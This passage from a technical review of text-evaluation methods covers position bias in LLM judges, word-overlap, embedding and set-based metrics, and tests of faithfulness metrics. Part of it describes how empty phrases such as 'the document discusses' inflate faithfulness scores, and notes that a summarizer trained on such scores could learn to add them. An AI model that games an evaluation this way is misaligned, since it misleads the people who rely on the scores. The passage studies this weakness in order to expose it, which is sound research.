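A fixed order can make a judge that favours a position look accurate. The standard setup of RewardBench, another benchmark for judges, places every preferred answer in the first slot, so a judge that always chose that slot would score 100%. Norman and colleagues randomized the positions to avoid this problem. They also recommend checking that position bias is below 0.10 before trusting a highly repeatable judge. A judge whose reversals cancel out would still pass a check based on the first slot's share, so testers should also set a limit on the reversal rate.

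Repeat runs are still useful as a baseline for the swap test. Zarei and colleagues repeated their forced-choice test three times on 50 of the articles, with the article placed last.

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between identical runs | Pairs reversed after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

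Order accounts for almost all of GPT-4o-mini's reversals, but random variation could account for more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's. Random reversals favour each slot equally often, and GPT-OSS-120b's split almost evenly in this layout, 11.3% to 12.3%. When the article came first, that model's reversals favoured the first slot by more than three to one, which random variation cannot explain.

### What the remedies cost and what they leave

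Suppose a tester wants to compare four summaries of the bridge page, which form six pairs.

| Method | Judge calls | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair once, in random order | 6 | Order still decides some verdicts, and the tester cannot see which |
| Each pair in both orders | 12 | Reversed pairs have no winner |
| Both orders, with ties and a written analysis of each summary | 16 | Few pairs have a consistent winner |
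| Each summary scored alone | 4 | Scores can shift with layout and wording |
| Three judges, each pair in both orders | 36 | The judges may share a bias |

Showing each pair of texts in random order protects a ranking of systems without extra judgements, since no system gains from its position on average. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements but shows which verdicts to distrust, because they reverse when the texts are swapped. The tester then has to drop the reversed pairs, count them as ties or give each text half a win, and should report how many there were.

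Allowing ties to avoid arbitrary choices can increase disagreement between the two orders. When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option to the plain prompt, reversals fell in seven of eight settings, but total order disagreement rose in six. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs now had a tie in one order only. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet its reversals in that layout rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so merely including the option in the prompt changed its other verdicts.

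Ties are still worth recording. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices cannot show how many pairs are equally good. If judges who must choose split 50–50 on two summaries, half may strongly prefer one and half the other, or all of them may see no difference.

Allowing ties worked better when the judge first analysed each summary separately. In this version of Zarei and colleagues' test, the judge wrote about each summary's factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency without naming a winner, then compared the two summaries on each criterion. Total disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge used the same criteria without the analysis or a tie option. This comparison overstates the benefit, because judging by criterion alone had increased disagreement in seven of eight settings. Compared with the plain forced-choice prompt, the full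 method reduced disagreement in seven settings but raised it from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

The method also produces fewer winners. The same summary won in both orders in 9% to 29% of comparisons, against 47% to 76% with the plain forced choice. Most of the rest were ties in both orders, which may be the right verdict for two fluent summaries of equal length. Median disagreement was still highest on informativeness, at 43%, compared with 15% on factual consistency, the criterion closest to faithfulness, and 4% on fluency.

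Scoring each summary alone removes this form of bias, because there are no longer two slots. Other irrelevant features can still affect the score. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed only the spacing, indentation or wording of student essays and asked four judges to grade them from 1 to 6, using ten essays per test. On average, the judges did worst when only the layout had changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected grade to only four of the ten paraphrased essays, though some of the misses may be ordinary grading errors that it would also have made on the originals.

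A panel of judges reduces errors that its members make independently, but does little about a bias they share. When the article came last, all four of Zarei and colleagues' judges favoured the second slot, three of them heavily, so a majority vote on a single order would favour it too. Showing each order to half the panel would counter this without requiring more judgements.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger panel of judges on pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where the same advertisement appeared. People had judged which version in each pair was better on six questions, such as how naturally it read. On this task, a majority vote of eight frontier models predicted the human choices less accurately than a single eight-billion-parameter model trained on such choices.

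A statistical model can estimate the effect of position and subtract it. In Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, each text i has a quality score sᵢ for a given judge, and the judge has a position term b. The log-odds that the judge prefers text i to text j are

sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first, and sᵢ − sⱼ − b if i comes second.

Suppose a judge prefers one kind of summary to another 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.94 and −0.99. Half their sum, 0.97, is the difference in quality, and half their difference, 1.97, is the position term. Without the position term, the judge would prefer the first kind about 73% of the time. Averaging the two percentages gives 61%, which identifies the same winner but understates the preference. Cai and colleagues show that a ranking model fitted to such averages is generally wrong for this reason.

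Zhang and colleagues point out in *BayesJudge* that showing a single pair in only one order cannot separate the effects of quality and position, since a rate of 95% could come from either or both. A larger set of comparisons can sometimes separate them even if each pair appears only once. Suppose a judge sees summary X before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z. The log-odds from the first two comparisons add up to the quality difference between X and Z plus 2b, where b is the effect of position. The log-odds from the third comparison equal the same quality difference plus b, so subtracting them from the sum leaves b.

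Cai and colleagues tested their model on human-preference benchmarks with five order-sensitive judges. When 95% of the comparisons appeared in one fixed order, a method that ignored order predicted human choices much less well, while theirs remained stable. Their method needs few judge calls, but it assumes that position affects a given judge equally in every comparison. DeepSeek-V3.1's results show that changing the prompt layout breaks this assumption. A judge that favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others also breaks it. Its estimated b could be close to zero, in which case the correction would leave its reversals in place.

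### Whether the strongest judges still favour a position

The best judges of early 2026 showed almost no positional bias when one answer was clearly better. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict after 2.2% of swaps and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 2.0%, even though Norman and colleagues had switched off or limited extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 was less stable, at 10.5%.

All three judges did much worse on close comparisons in Ai and colleagues' test of September 2026, which covered eight judges, including newer models such as Kimi K3. The most stable of the eight gave inconsistent verdicts after 24.4% of swaps, and the average was 31.4%. These figures include changes between a tie and a winner, so they correspond to the 30% in the invented example rather than the 20%, and random variation probably accounts for some of the changes. Even so, a judge that changes 2% of its verdicts on one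 benchmark can change a quarter of them on another. Two good summaries of the same page are more like the advertising pairs than like a right and a wrong answer.

Ai and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon, so their results may not apply to the newest models. A team that plans to use one of these as a judge can run the swap test on its own material. With 100 pairs, a measured reversal rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. That is precise enough to tell a serious problem from a negligible one, but not to rank two judges whose rates differ by a few percentage points.

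## Scoring the overall quality of open-ended text

An LLM judge needs at least one model call to compare two summaries, and the result can depend on their order. Quality scores usually take less compute. BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT compare a text with a reference, an example of good output written by a person. MAUVE compares a whole set of generated texts with a set of human-written ones. None of these five scores uses the source document.

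In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. They counted 95 uses of BLEU and 92 of ROUGE, compared with 40 of BERTScore, 10 of BLEURT and 8 of MAUVE. The papers gave no reason for choosing about 77% of the metrics. More than 60% of the papers that used BLEU or ROUGE omitted implementation details, although different versions can give incompatible scores.

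### Word overlap with a reference

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced several measures that count the words, word sequences and word pairs a summary shares with human summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Its recall is the share of the human summary's words that appear in the summary being scored, and its precision is the share of the scored summary's words that appear in the human one. F1 combines the two.

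BLEU, which dates from 2002 and was first used for translation, is based on precision. It calculates the share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

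Suppose the reference for the bridge page is "Engineers closed the Harrow Street bridge on Monday because of cracked beams. The council expects repairs to take six weeks." One model copies this but changes "six weeks" to "nine weeks". Another paraphrases it faithfully: "Harrow Street bridge shut on Monday after engineers found cracked beams. The council thinks the work will last six weeks." The table shows scores for both, for a copy that adds "built in 1931" after "bridge", and for a copy that stops after the first sentence. The calculation ignores punctuation and capital letters.

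| Summary | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "nine weeks" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Adds "built in 1931" | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| First sentence only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The wrong number changes one word in 20, so it lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.05. In a 200-word summary, it would lower the score by 0.005. The paraphrase contains no error, but it doesn't match seven of the reference's words or most of its longer word sequences, and its BLEU score is a quarter of the false summary's. The invented date doesn't lower recall, because the summary still contains every word of the reference.

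Both metrics rely on good outputs using the same words as the reference. More references help, since the paraphrase would score well against one that contained "shut" and "the work". But references cannot cover every acceptable summary.

### Similarity of embeddings and scores learned from ratings

BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings, so "shut" can match "closed". A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on its context. The metric then calculates the similarity sᵢⱼ between token i of the output and token j of the reference, with a maximum of 1. For an output of m tokens and a reference of n tokens, *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) gives the formulas as

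precision = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ and recall = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ.

F1 again combines the two. The paraphrase should score much better on this measure, but so should the text with the wrong number. "Six" and "nine" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are likely to be close. If their similarity were 0.9 and every other word matched perfectly, precision would be (19 + 0.9)/20, or 0.995. The error would then lower the score by a tenth as much as it did on ROUGE-1.

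BLEURT is a model trained to predict how people would rate an output. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) describes its training in three stages. It starts from BERT, a general language model. It then trains on a large set of Wikipedia sentences paired with altered versions, made for example by dropping words or translating the sentence into another language and back. For each pair, the model learns to predict several existing scores, including BLEU and BERTScore, and whether one sentence entails the other. Finally, it trains on data for the task, typically human ratings.

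The synthetic pairs help when ratings are scarce. *BLEURT* (2020) was also designed to stay accurate on text unlike the rated examples. A learned score still depends on what the raters cared about. If they didn't mark fluent sentences down for wrong numbers, the model probably won't either.

All four metrics become less useful as the number of acceptable outputs grows. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *OpenMEVA*, asked people to rate 1,000 short machine-written stories and 1,000 longer ones. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was −0.02 for the short stories and −0.05 for the longer ones, and BERTScore's was 0.13 and 0.03. Each story had only one human-written reference, and a good story can have a completely different plot from the reference. The story generators date from 2020 or earlier, but newer generators would not remove this problem.

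### Comparing whole sets of text

MAUVE avoids the need for matching references. Instead of asking whether one story resembles another, it measures whether a model's stories as a group resemble human stories as a group. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns every text in both sets into a list of numbers, called its features.
2. A clustering algorithm groups texts with similar features, mixing the two sets together.
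3. The metric calculates what share of each set falls in each cluster. Call the shares P for the generated set and Q for the human set.
4. It compares P and Q with mixtures of the two, M = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1.

Each mixture gives one point on a curve, with coordinates e^(−c·KL(P‖M)) and e^(−c·KL(Q‖M)). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant c is usually 5. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve, with a maximum of 1.

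Suppose there are two clusters, and the human texts split evenly between them while 90% of the generated texts fall in the first. An equal mixture of the two distributions is (0.7, 0.3). The divergences from this mixture are 0.116 for the generated texts and 0.087 for the human texts, which gives the point (0.56, 0.65). Identical sets would give (1, 1).

A MAUVE score describes a whole set of texts, so it cannot show which ones are bad. It also depends on the features used to represent the texts, because MAUVE cannot distinguish two texts with the same features.

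### Planted errors and a positional bias in MAUVE

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested metrics by scoring human-written text before and after planting an error in it. A metric failed if the damaged version did not score worse. The tests are now four years old, but BERTScore and MAUVE, two of the metrics tested, remain in use.

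BERTScore's F1 did not penalize news summaries when the researchers cut off their ends. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose enough to offset the drop. The researchers suggest that different summaries of the same article agree most in their opening words, so cutting the end removes the words that match worst. They recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight. Every metric gave lower scores to shortened single-sentence translations, where the human versions were nearly identical.

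The test of MAUVE used Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens in which ten consecutive tokens were replaced with random ones. The table shows MAUVE scores computed with features from GPT-2, the default at the time, and from RoBERTa, which attends to text in both directions.

| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
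| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

When MAUVE used GPT-2 features, the same error lowered the score by 1% if placed at the start of the text and by 99% if placed at the end. This is positional bias in the metric itself. MAUVE takes its features from the last token, and GPT-2's attention falls mostly on nearby tokens, so the features contain little information about the opening. If one model garbled its first sentence and another its last, this version of MAUVE would score the first model far higher. It would also exaggerate late errors, which makes it a poor tool for testing whether errors gather late in the output.

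MAUVE with RoBERTa, however, did not detect swapped sentences. With a third model, ELECTRA, it detected them but penalized missing articles and prepositions more severely than other metrics did.

Other scores could be exploited in different ways. Researchers often treat low perplexity, which means the text is predictable, as a sign of fluency. Random strings made from the ten most common four-token sequences in the collection had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for the human paragraphs. UniEval, a trained metric, asks a model yes-or-no questions about a summary. A "summary" that said only that the answer was yes and the summary was coherent scored 0.905, above the 0.864 for human summaries.

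All the errors in this study were artificial and all the text was English. He and colleagues left factual errors for later work.

### CHORD and harmless paraphrases

CHORD, the metric in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is meant to measure coherence, or how well the parts of a text fit together. A metric whose score changes when a text is damaged might change after any edit, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared damaged texts with harmless paraphrases of the same originals.

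CHORD puts each text into a prompt that asks what the passage means "in one word", considering its coherence and the order of its ideas. The model never writes that word. CHORD takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, from the third-to-last layer of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It then measures how far apart the generated and human sets are:

distance = average k(g, g′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(g, r).

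Here g and g′ are hidden states of generated texts, r and r′ are those of human texts, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two states move apart. If the two sets have the same distribution, the distance is close to zero.

The test used 500 human passages from the web, Wikipedia and Reddit. The table shows how far each score moved under nine kinds of damage at their most severe, in standard deviations of the score between two sets of undamaged human text. The MAUVE column uses a related distance based on the same clusters, because the usual score stops falling near zero. The scales differ, so each number should be compared with the last row of its column.

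| Change to the text | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with ELECTRA | CHORD, 27B | CHORD, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect reversed | 23.1 | 3.0 | 25.6 | 17.4 |
| Contradiction | 27.6 | 2.6 | 84.3 | 26.9 |
| Illogical transition | 21.0 | 3.7 | 331 | 109 |
| Drift to another topic | 18.9 | 2.4 | 79.7 | 27.5 |
| Sentences reordered | 24.5 | 13.7 | 358 | 96.3 |
| Words shuffled | 1.1 | 72.5 | 740 | 344 |
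| Sentences repeated | 56.5 | 89.7 | 857 | 671 |
| Sentences from a diffusion language model | 35.8 | 81.2 | 1,150 | 882 |
| Sentences from other human documents | 44.9 | 76.2 | 1,082 | 726 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 27.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 10.9 |

With GPT-2 features, MAUVE changed by 27.6 for contradictions and 27.3 for paraphrases, so such a shift cannot be used to tell whether a model has started to contradict itself or has only changed its style. Using ELECTRA features instead made MAUVE less sensitive to both paraphrases and contradictions.

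CHORD with the 27B model responded more strongly to all nine kinds of damage than to paraphrase, and the 95% intervals excluded chance. The comparison is fairest for the first four rows, where both the damage and the paraphrase changed up to three sentences. Shuffling and repetition could affect every sentence, so those large responses may partly reflect how much text changed. The label "cause and effect reversed" is imprecise, because one published example changes "opt out" to "opt in", which reverses the meaning of the text without reversing a causal relationship.

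Most of the improvement comes from CHORD's features. GPT-2's features combined with CHORD's distance detected only three kinds of damage, while CHORD's features combined with MAUVE's clustering detected all nine.

The prompt also reduced positional bias in a test with the 9B model. When the features came from the last token without a prompt, one off-topic sentence produced a response 16.4 times as strong at the end of a passage as at the start. With CHORD's prompt, the ratio was 1.7.

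### How far CHORD's result extends

Detecting subtle damage requires a large model. The 9B version missed reversed causes at every layer the researchers used. In 12 tests covering the first four kinds of damage at three levels of severity, it detected the damage in 5, while the 27B version detected it in 10. Models of 24 and 27 billion parameters from two other developers also caught all nine kinds at full severity, but two 8-billion-parameter models missed some. With the same prompt, the largest GPT-2 detected only 2 of 40 damaged sets and usually responded more to the paraphrase than to the damage.

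Two small versions, with 2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters, detected all nine. They had learned to imitate the 27B model's hidden states, and a quarter of their training examples came from material on contradictions and reversed causes. They might do worse on kinds of damage they had not seen.

CHORD's rankings also agreed with human judgments. People had compared texts from eight versions of GPT-2 and judged which made more sense, and CHORD's ranking of the versions had a correlation of 0.98 with theirs. MAUVE with ELECTRA reached 0.93, a small difference given that only eight versions were ranked. MAUVE with GPT-2 had a correlation of −0.19, although the original MAUVE study found strong agreement using longer texts and larger samples.

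CHORD ranked only small or old systems, all with fewer than two billion parameters. Liu and colleagues did not test it on output from current frontier models, on other languages, or on failures of planning in long documents. They found that the same Qwen model, when asked to rate each passage's coherence from 0 to 10, detected all nine kinds of damage, and its ratings hardly changed for paraphrases (0.3). CHORD separated the damaged sets more widely from normal variation, but a prompted judge can also identify the bad passages.

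### Real answers, random answers and better systems

People expect a quality score to distinguish a real answer from an irrelevant one and a better system from a worse one. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) separates these two tasks.

The researchers took 11,528 open-ended questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, such as what to rename the Earth, and had five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer each one. The metrics compared every answer with the replies people had posted, typically 14 per question. As a baseline, they paired each question's replies with a model's answer to a different question. They measured differences with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

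| Metric | Real answers, range across models | Random answers | Largest d between two models | The same after controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of whole answers | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 | below 0.1 | – |
| BERTScore precision | 84.8 to 86.7 | 83.5 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| MoverScore | −2.1 to −0.8 | −6.7 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 | 0.40 | – |

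Cosine similarity compares one embedding of the whole answer with one of the reply. It was best at separating real answers from random ones, with a d of about 2, compared with 0.8 for BERTScore precision. But it gave all five models nearly the same score.

A BERTScore of 85% means little without a baseline, because even an answer to the wrong question scores 84%. BERTScore precision seemed to rank the models best, but its ranking almost matched their order from shortest to longest answers. Qwen2.5 averaged 12 words per answer and Llama 3.1 averaged 33, and a short answer can match a short reply more completely. When the researchers removed the effect of length, the difference in BERTScore precision almost disappeared. The difference in MoverScore, which measures how far the word embeddings of one text must move to match those of another, was smaller, but most of it remained.

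Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that no metric they tested does both jobs well. The evidence on the second job is weaker, because they had no human ratings to show which models were better. The five models may be about equally good. Three LLM judges also found little difference between them, apart from relevance scores that tended to favour longer answers.

The first job is also easier than it sounds, because an answer to a different question is usually about another subject, and a metric can reject it by topic alone. Such a metric would still accept a bridge summary with "nine weeks", since that summary is on topic.

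### Why a quality score cannot replace a check of faithfulness

A reference summary is a poor substitute for the source. It omits facts that the source supports, so a summary that correctly includes them loses precision. It can also contain information that the source lacks, as many of the journalists' summaries in Maynez and colleagues' study did, and a model that reproduced those additions would score higher.

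Measuring coherence is not enough to detect hallucinations either. A summary that wrongly gives a duration as "nine weeks" and never mentions it again does not contradict itself. CHORD's standard prompt contains only the summary, so nothing in the prompt reveals the error.

Combining several qualities in one number can also hide a decline in one of them. Suppose a new model's fluency and coverage scores both rise from 0.70 to 0.90, while its faithfulness, the share of its claims that are supported, falls from 95% to 80%. The average of the three rises from 0.78 to 0.87, although the share of unsupported claims has quadrupled. The tester would notice this only by looking at faithfulness separately.

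Adding the source to the calculation can help. In a small trial, Liu and colleagues gave CHORD's model both a passage and an answer to a question about it. Sets of answers with altered numbers scored 258.7 and sets with altered names 112.0, while correct paraphrases scored −0.4. They claim only to show that the approach is feasible. The score still describes a whole set, so an editor would not learn which answers to correct. A few errors in a large set might also go unnoticed. In a similar trial, CHORD reliably detected unsafe responses when they made up 5% of a set but not 2%.

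### When each kind of score is useful

Word overlap works best when there are few acceptable outputs, as with a fixed safety notice that a model must reproduce. It can quickly show whether a software update has changed a system's output, but not whether the change is an improvement. It can also expose attempts to game a more complex metric. The fake summary that scored well on UniEval scored only 0.126 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.286 for the real ones.

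Embedding scores are useful for finding off-topic answers, provided the tester also scores some mismatched pairs. BLEURT makes sense when people have rated similar outputs for the quality being measured. A team could check whether BLEURT suits its own texts by having people rate a small sample of them.

Set-based metrics suit tasks with no natural reference, such as story writing, where a developer has hundreds of outputs and wants to know whether a new model produces repetitive or incoherent text. The texts being compared must be the same length, because length can change the scores substantially. When Liu and colleagues cut the texts at 512 tokens instead of 384, one GPT-2 model's MAUVE score rose from 0.58 to 0.83, while another system's fell from 0.73 to 0.06.

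## Testing whether a faithfulness metric responds to facts or to wording

A faithfulness metric compares a text with its source, but its score can depend on wording. Suppose the bridge page says the council expects repairs to take six weeks, but a summary says nine. Correcting the number should raise the summary's score, while changing "closed" to "shut" in "Engineers closed the bridge" should not affect it.

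A sound metric passes both a directional test, in which correcting an error raises the score, and an invariance test, in which paraphrasing leaves the score about the same. The sizes of the changes also matter. If a correction adds 0.05 but paraphrases often move the score by 0.10, you can't tell from a rise of 0.05 whether the summary became more faithful.

### Planted errors

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set out five conditions for a sound metric:

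1. Its scores have usable bounds. The upper bound is the score of a faithful summary, and the lower bound is the score of a summary of some other document.
2. The score falls as the number of errors rises.
3. This holds for every common type of error.
4. It also holds for different kinds of text.
5. The scores agree with human judgments.

To test the second condition, the researchers inserted one, two or three errors into human-written summaries and correlated the number of errors with the average score. They did this separately for errors in entities, such as names, and for other errors, using two collections of news and one of dialogues.

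Some metrics rose as the number of errors increased. For one-sentence BBC summaries with non-entity errors, ROUGE-1 measured against the article rose from 10.61 with no errors to 10.92 with three. FEQA, a question-answering metric, fell from 27.9 to 15.8 after three entity errors but only to 26.1 after three non-entity errors. Its correlation with the number of errors was −1.00 in both cases, because correlation measures how consistently a score falls, not how far. The size of a drop can be judged against the gap between a metric's scores for correct and unrelated summaries. BERTScore gave 83.8 to the correct summaries and 80.1 to an unrelated one, so the 0.55 points it lost after three entity errors were about 15% of that gap.

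Planted errors can also be easier to detect than real ones. On 250 machine-written BBC summaries, FEQA's correlation with the number of errors was 0.04, when it should have been clearly negative.

Gabriel and colleagues call the third condition "robustness", but they mean robustness across types of error. None of the five conditions requires the score to stay the same when only the wording changes.

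### Surface features and hard cases

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested whether six metrics respond to facts and whether they respond to wording. The metrics were QuestEval, the trained version of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and an LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini prompted for a consistency score).

They first examined how far surface features could account for the metrics' success. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels of faithfulness from features such as the word pairs and entities a summary shares with its source, the share of words that are new, and how much shorter the summary is. The network could not check facts. They then sorted new summaries by its predictions. A summary was "easy" if the network labeled it correctly with reasonable confidence, "hard" if it labeled it incorrectly with reasonable confidence,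 and "medium" if it was among the fifth on which the network was least confident.

All six metrics did worse on hard cases than on easy ones. Performance dropped sharply for QuestEval and SummaC, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and the judge. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that the metrics may rely on superficial cues.

Faulty labels probably explain some of the drop. If a person mislabels an easy case, the network's correct prediction counts as a confident mistake and the case moves to the hard group. An audit of two fact-checking benchmarks found that 6.6% of labels were wrong. At that rate, if the network matches the truth 75% of the time, about 17% of its apparent mistakes would be mislabelled cases, compared with 2% of its apparent successes, ignoring the confidence cut-off. Even a perfect metric would therefore seem to do worse on hard cases.

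### Corrections and harmless edits

The more direct test paired summaries containing known errors with versions that a person had corrected using as few changes as possible. A GPT-4 model also rewrote the faulty summaries in ways meant to leave the factual content unchanged, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, substituting synonyms or reordering sentences.

The corrections did not meaningfully improve QuestEval's or SummaC's scores. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck responded to corrections but also to some harmless edits. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with a negation, as when "the author mistakenly believed" became "the author did not realize". The GPT-4o-mini judge was the only metric whose scores consistently rose after corrections and changed little after harmless edits.

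One of the edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source. For every metric except QuestEval and the judge, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the errors did. Some increase is legitimate if the metric averages over claims. With a perfect verifier, a summary with one supported and one unsupported claim scores 0.5. Adding a supported claim raises the score to 0.67, and correcting the unsupported one raises it to 1. But the addition can never raise a perfect verifier's average above that of the fully corrected summary, so a metric that rises more after the addition gives too little weight to the correction.

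### Raising a score with empty sentences

If a metric rewards superficial cues, someone can add those cues on purpose. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries, and found "the document" and "document discusses" among them. They used these pairs to build two phrases, the fragment "the document discusses" and a statement, worded to suit each metric, that the summary was consistent with the document.

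Neither phrase contains any information from the source, yet when the researchers submitted one in place of the summary, SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored it more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summary. Appending a phrase to the summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors. This gain was often larger than the difference in score between summaries from large models, such as GPT-4, and those from much smaller ones, whereas the judge's scores barely changed.

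The researchers chose these examples to show the effect at its clearest.

| Metric | Claim | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding offers benefits in terms of confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
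| MiniCheck | Water has "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

With a threshold of 0.5, adding the phrase would change the first three claims from rejected to accepted. For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is almost exactly the average of the two separate scores, so the phrase may not have raised the claim's own score. In that case, reporting the lowest claim score instead of the average would remove the benefit. For SummaC and AlignScore, the combined score is well above the average, so another remedy is needed. Deleting sentences that make no claim about the subject, and then scoring the rest, would work for all four metrics.

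Ramprasad and Wallace consider the objection that the metrics were not built to score phrases like these. They reply that people present the metrics as suitable for any document and summary. A summarizer trained to maximize one of these scores could also learn to add such phrases without anyone intending to cheat, because training would reward them.

### Judges that rely on what they already know

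The GPT-4o-mini judge was the steadiest of the six metrics, but what it had learned in training influenced its scores. To measure this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs claims from Wikipedia with false variants and with articles altered to support those variants. If an altered article places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a summary that says "Rome" is faithful and one that says "Paris" is not, even though the tower is in Paris.

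A judge that relied only on the source would separate the two summaries equally well whether the article was true or false. The GPT-4o-mini judge separated them less clearly when the article was false. It gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was true.

The 3.1% figure includes only complete reversals. The gap between the two scores also generally narrowed, so a fixed threshold could misclassify more than 3.1% of summaries. The problem is most likely to affect fiction, documents with mistakes, and news more recent than the judge's training data.

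Newer judges still differ in how much lower they score texts based on counterfactual data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from factual, fictional and counterfactual versions of structured data. On a five-point faithfulness scale, a Kimi judge scored the texts from counterfactual data 0.049 points lower than those from factual data, while a DeepSeek judge scored them 0.177 points lower. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores also depended on whether the data were factual. Because the judge and the humans scored the same texts, this gap comes from the scoring, not the writing.

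A judge may also be worse at grading how bad a text is. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) damaged correct answers by known degrees and checked whether each metric's scores tracked the amount of damage. Multi-step methods, such as the factual correctness metric in RAGAS, tracked it better than LLM judges did. This is compatible with Ramprasad and Wallace's result, because a judge could reliably score a corrected text above a faulty one and still give nearly the same score to a text with one error and a text with three.

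### Rewording summaries of long documents

Mujahid and colleagues applied the second half of the test to human-written summaries of long documents: 260 summaries of science-fiction stories, 351 of court judgments and 100 of collections of scientific papers. They had GPT-4o rewrite each summary in seven ways. They tested six metrics: AlignScore, UniEval, MiniCheck, both versions of SummaC, and BARTScore, which is based on the probability that a language model assigns to the summary given the source.

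The table gives the average scores for court judgments. The last column gives the share of rewritten sentences that an entailment model classified as contradicting the original summary.

| Version of the summary | BARTScore | SummaC, fixed rule | SummaC, trained | AlignScore | UniEval | MiniCheck | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.84 | – |
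| Synonyms | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.3% |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.1% |
| Paraphrased | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.4% |
| Simplified | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.2% |
| Shortened | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.7% |
| Negated | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 56.0% |
| Irrelevant source sentence added | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 3.0% |

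Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's scores by 27% and the trained SummaC's by 36%. Every kind of rewording lowered BARTScore's scores by 31% to 56%. UniEval and MiniCheck were much steadier, except when GPT-4o introduced negations. Their scores then fell by more than half, and also fell by about 40% or more on the stories and papers.

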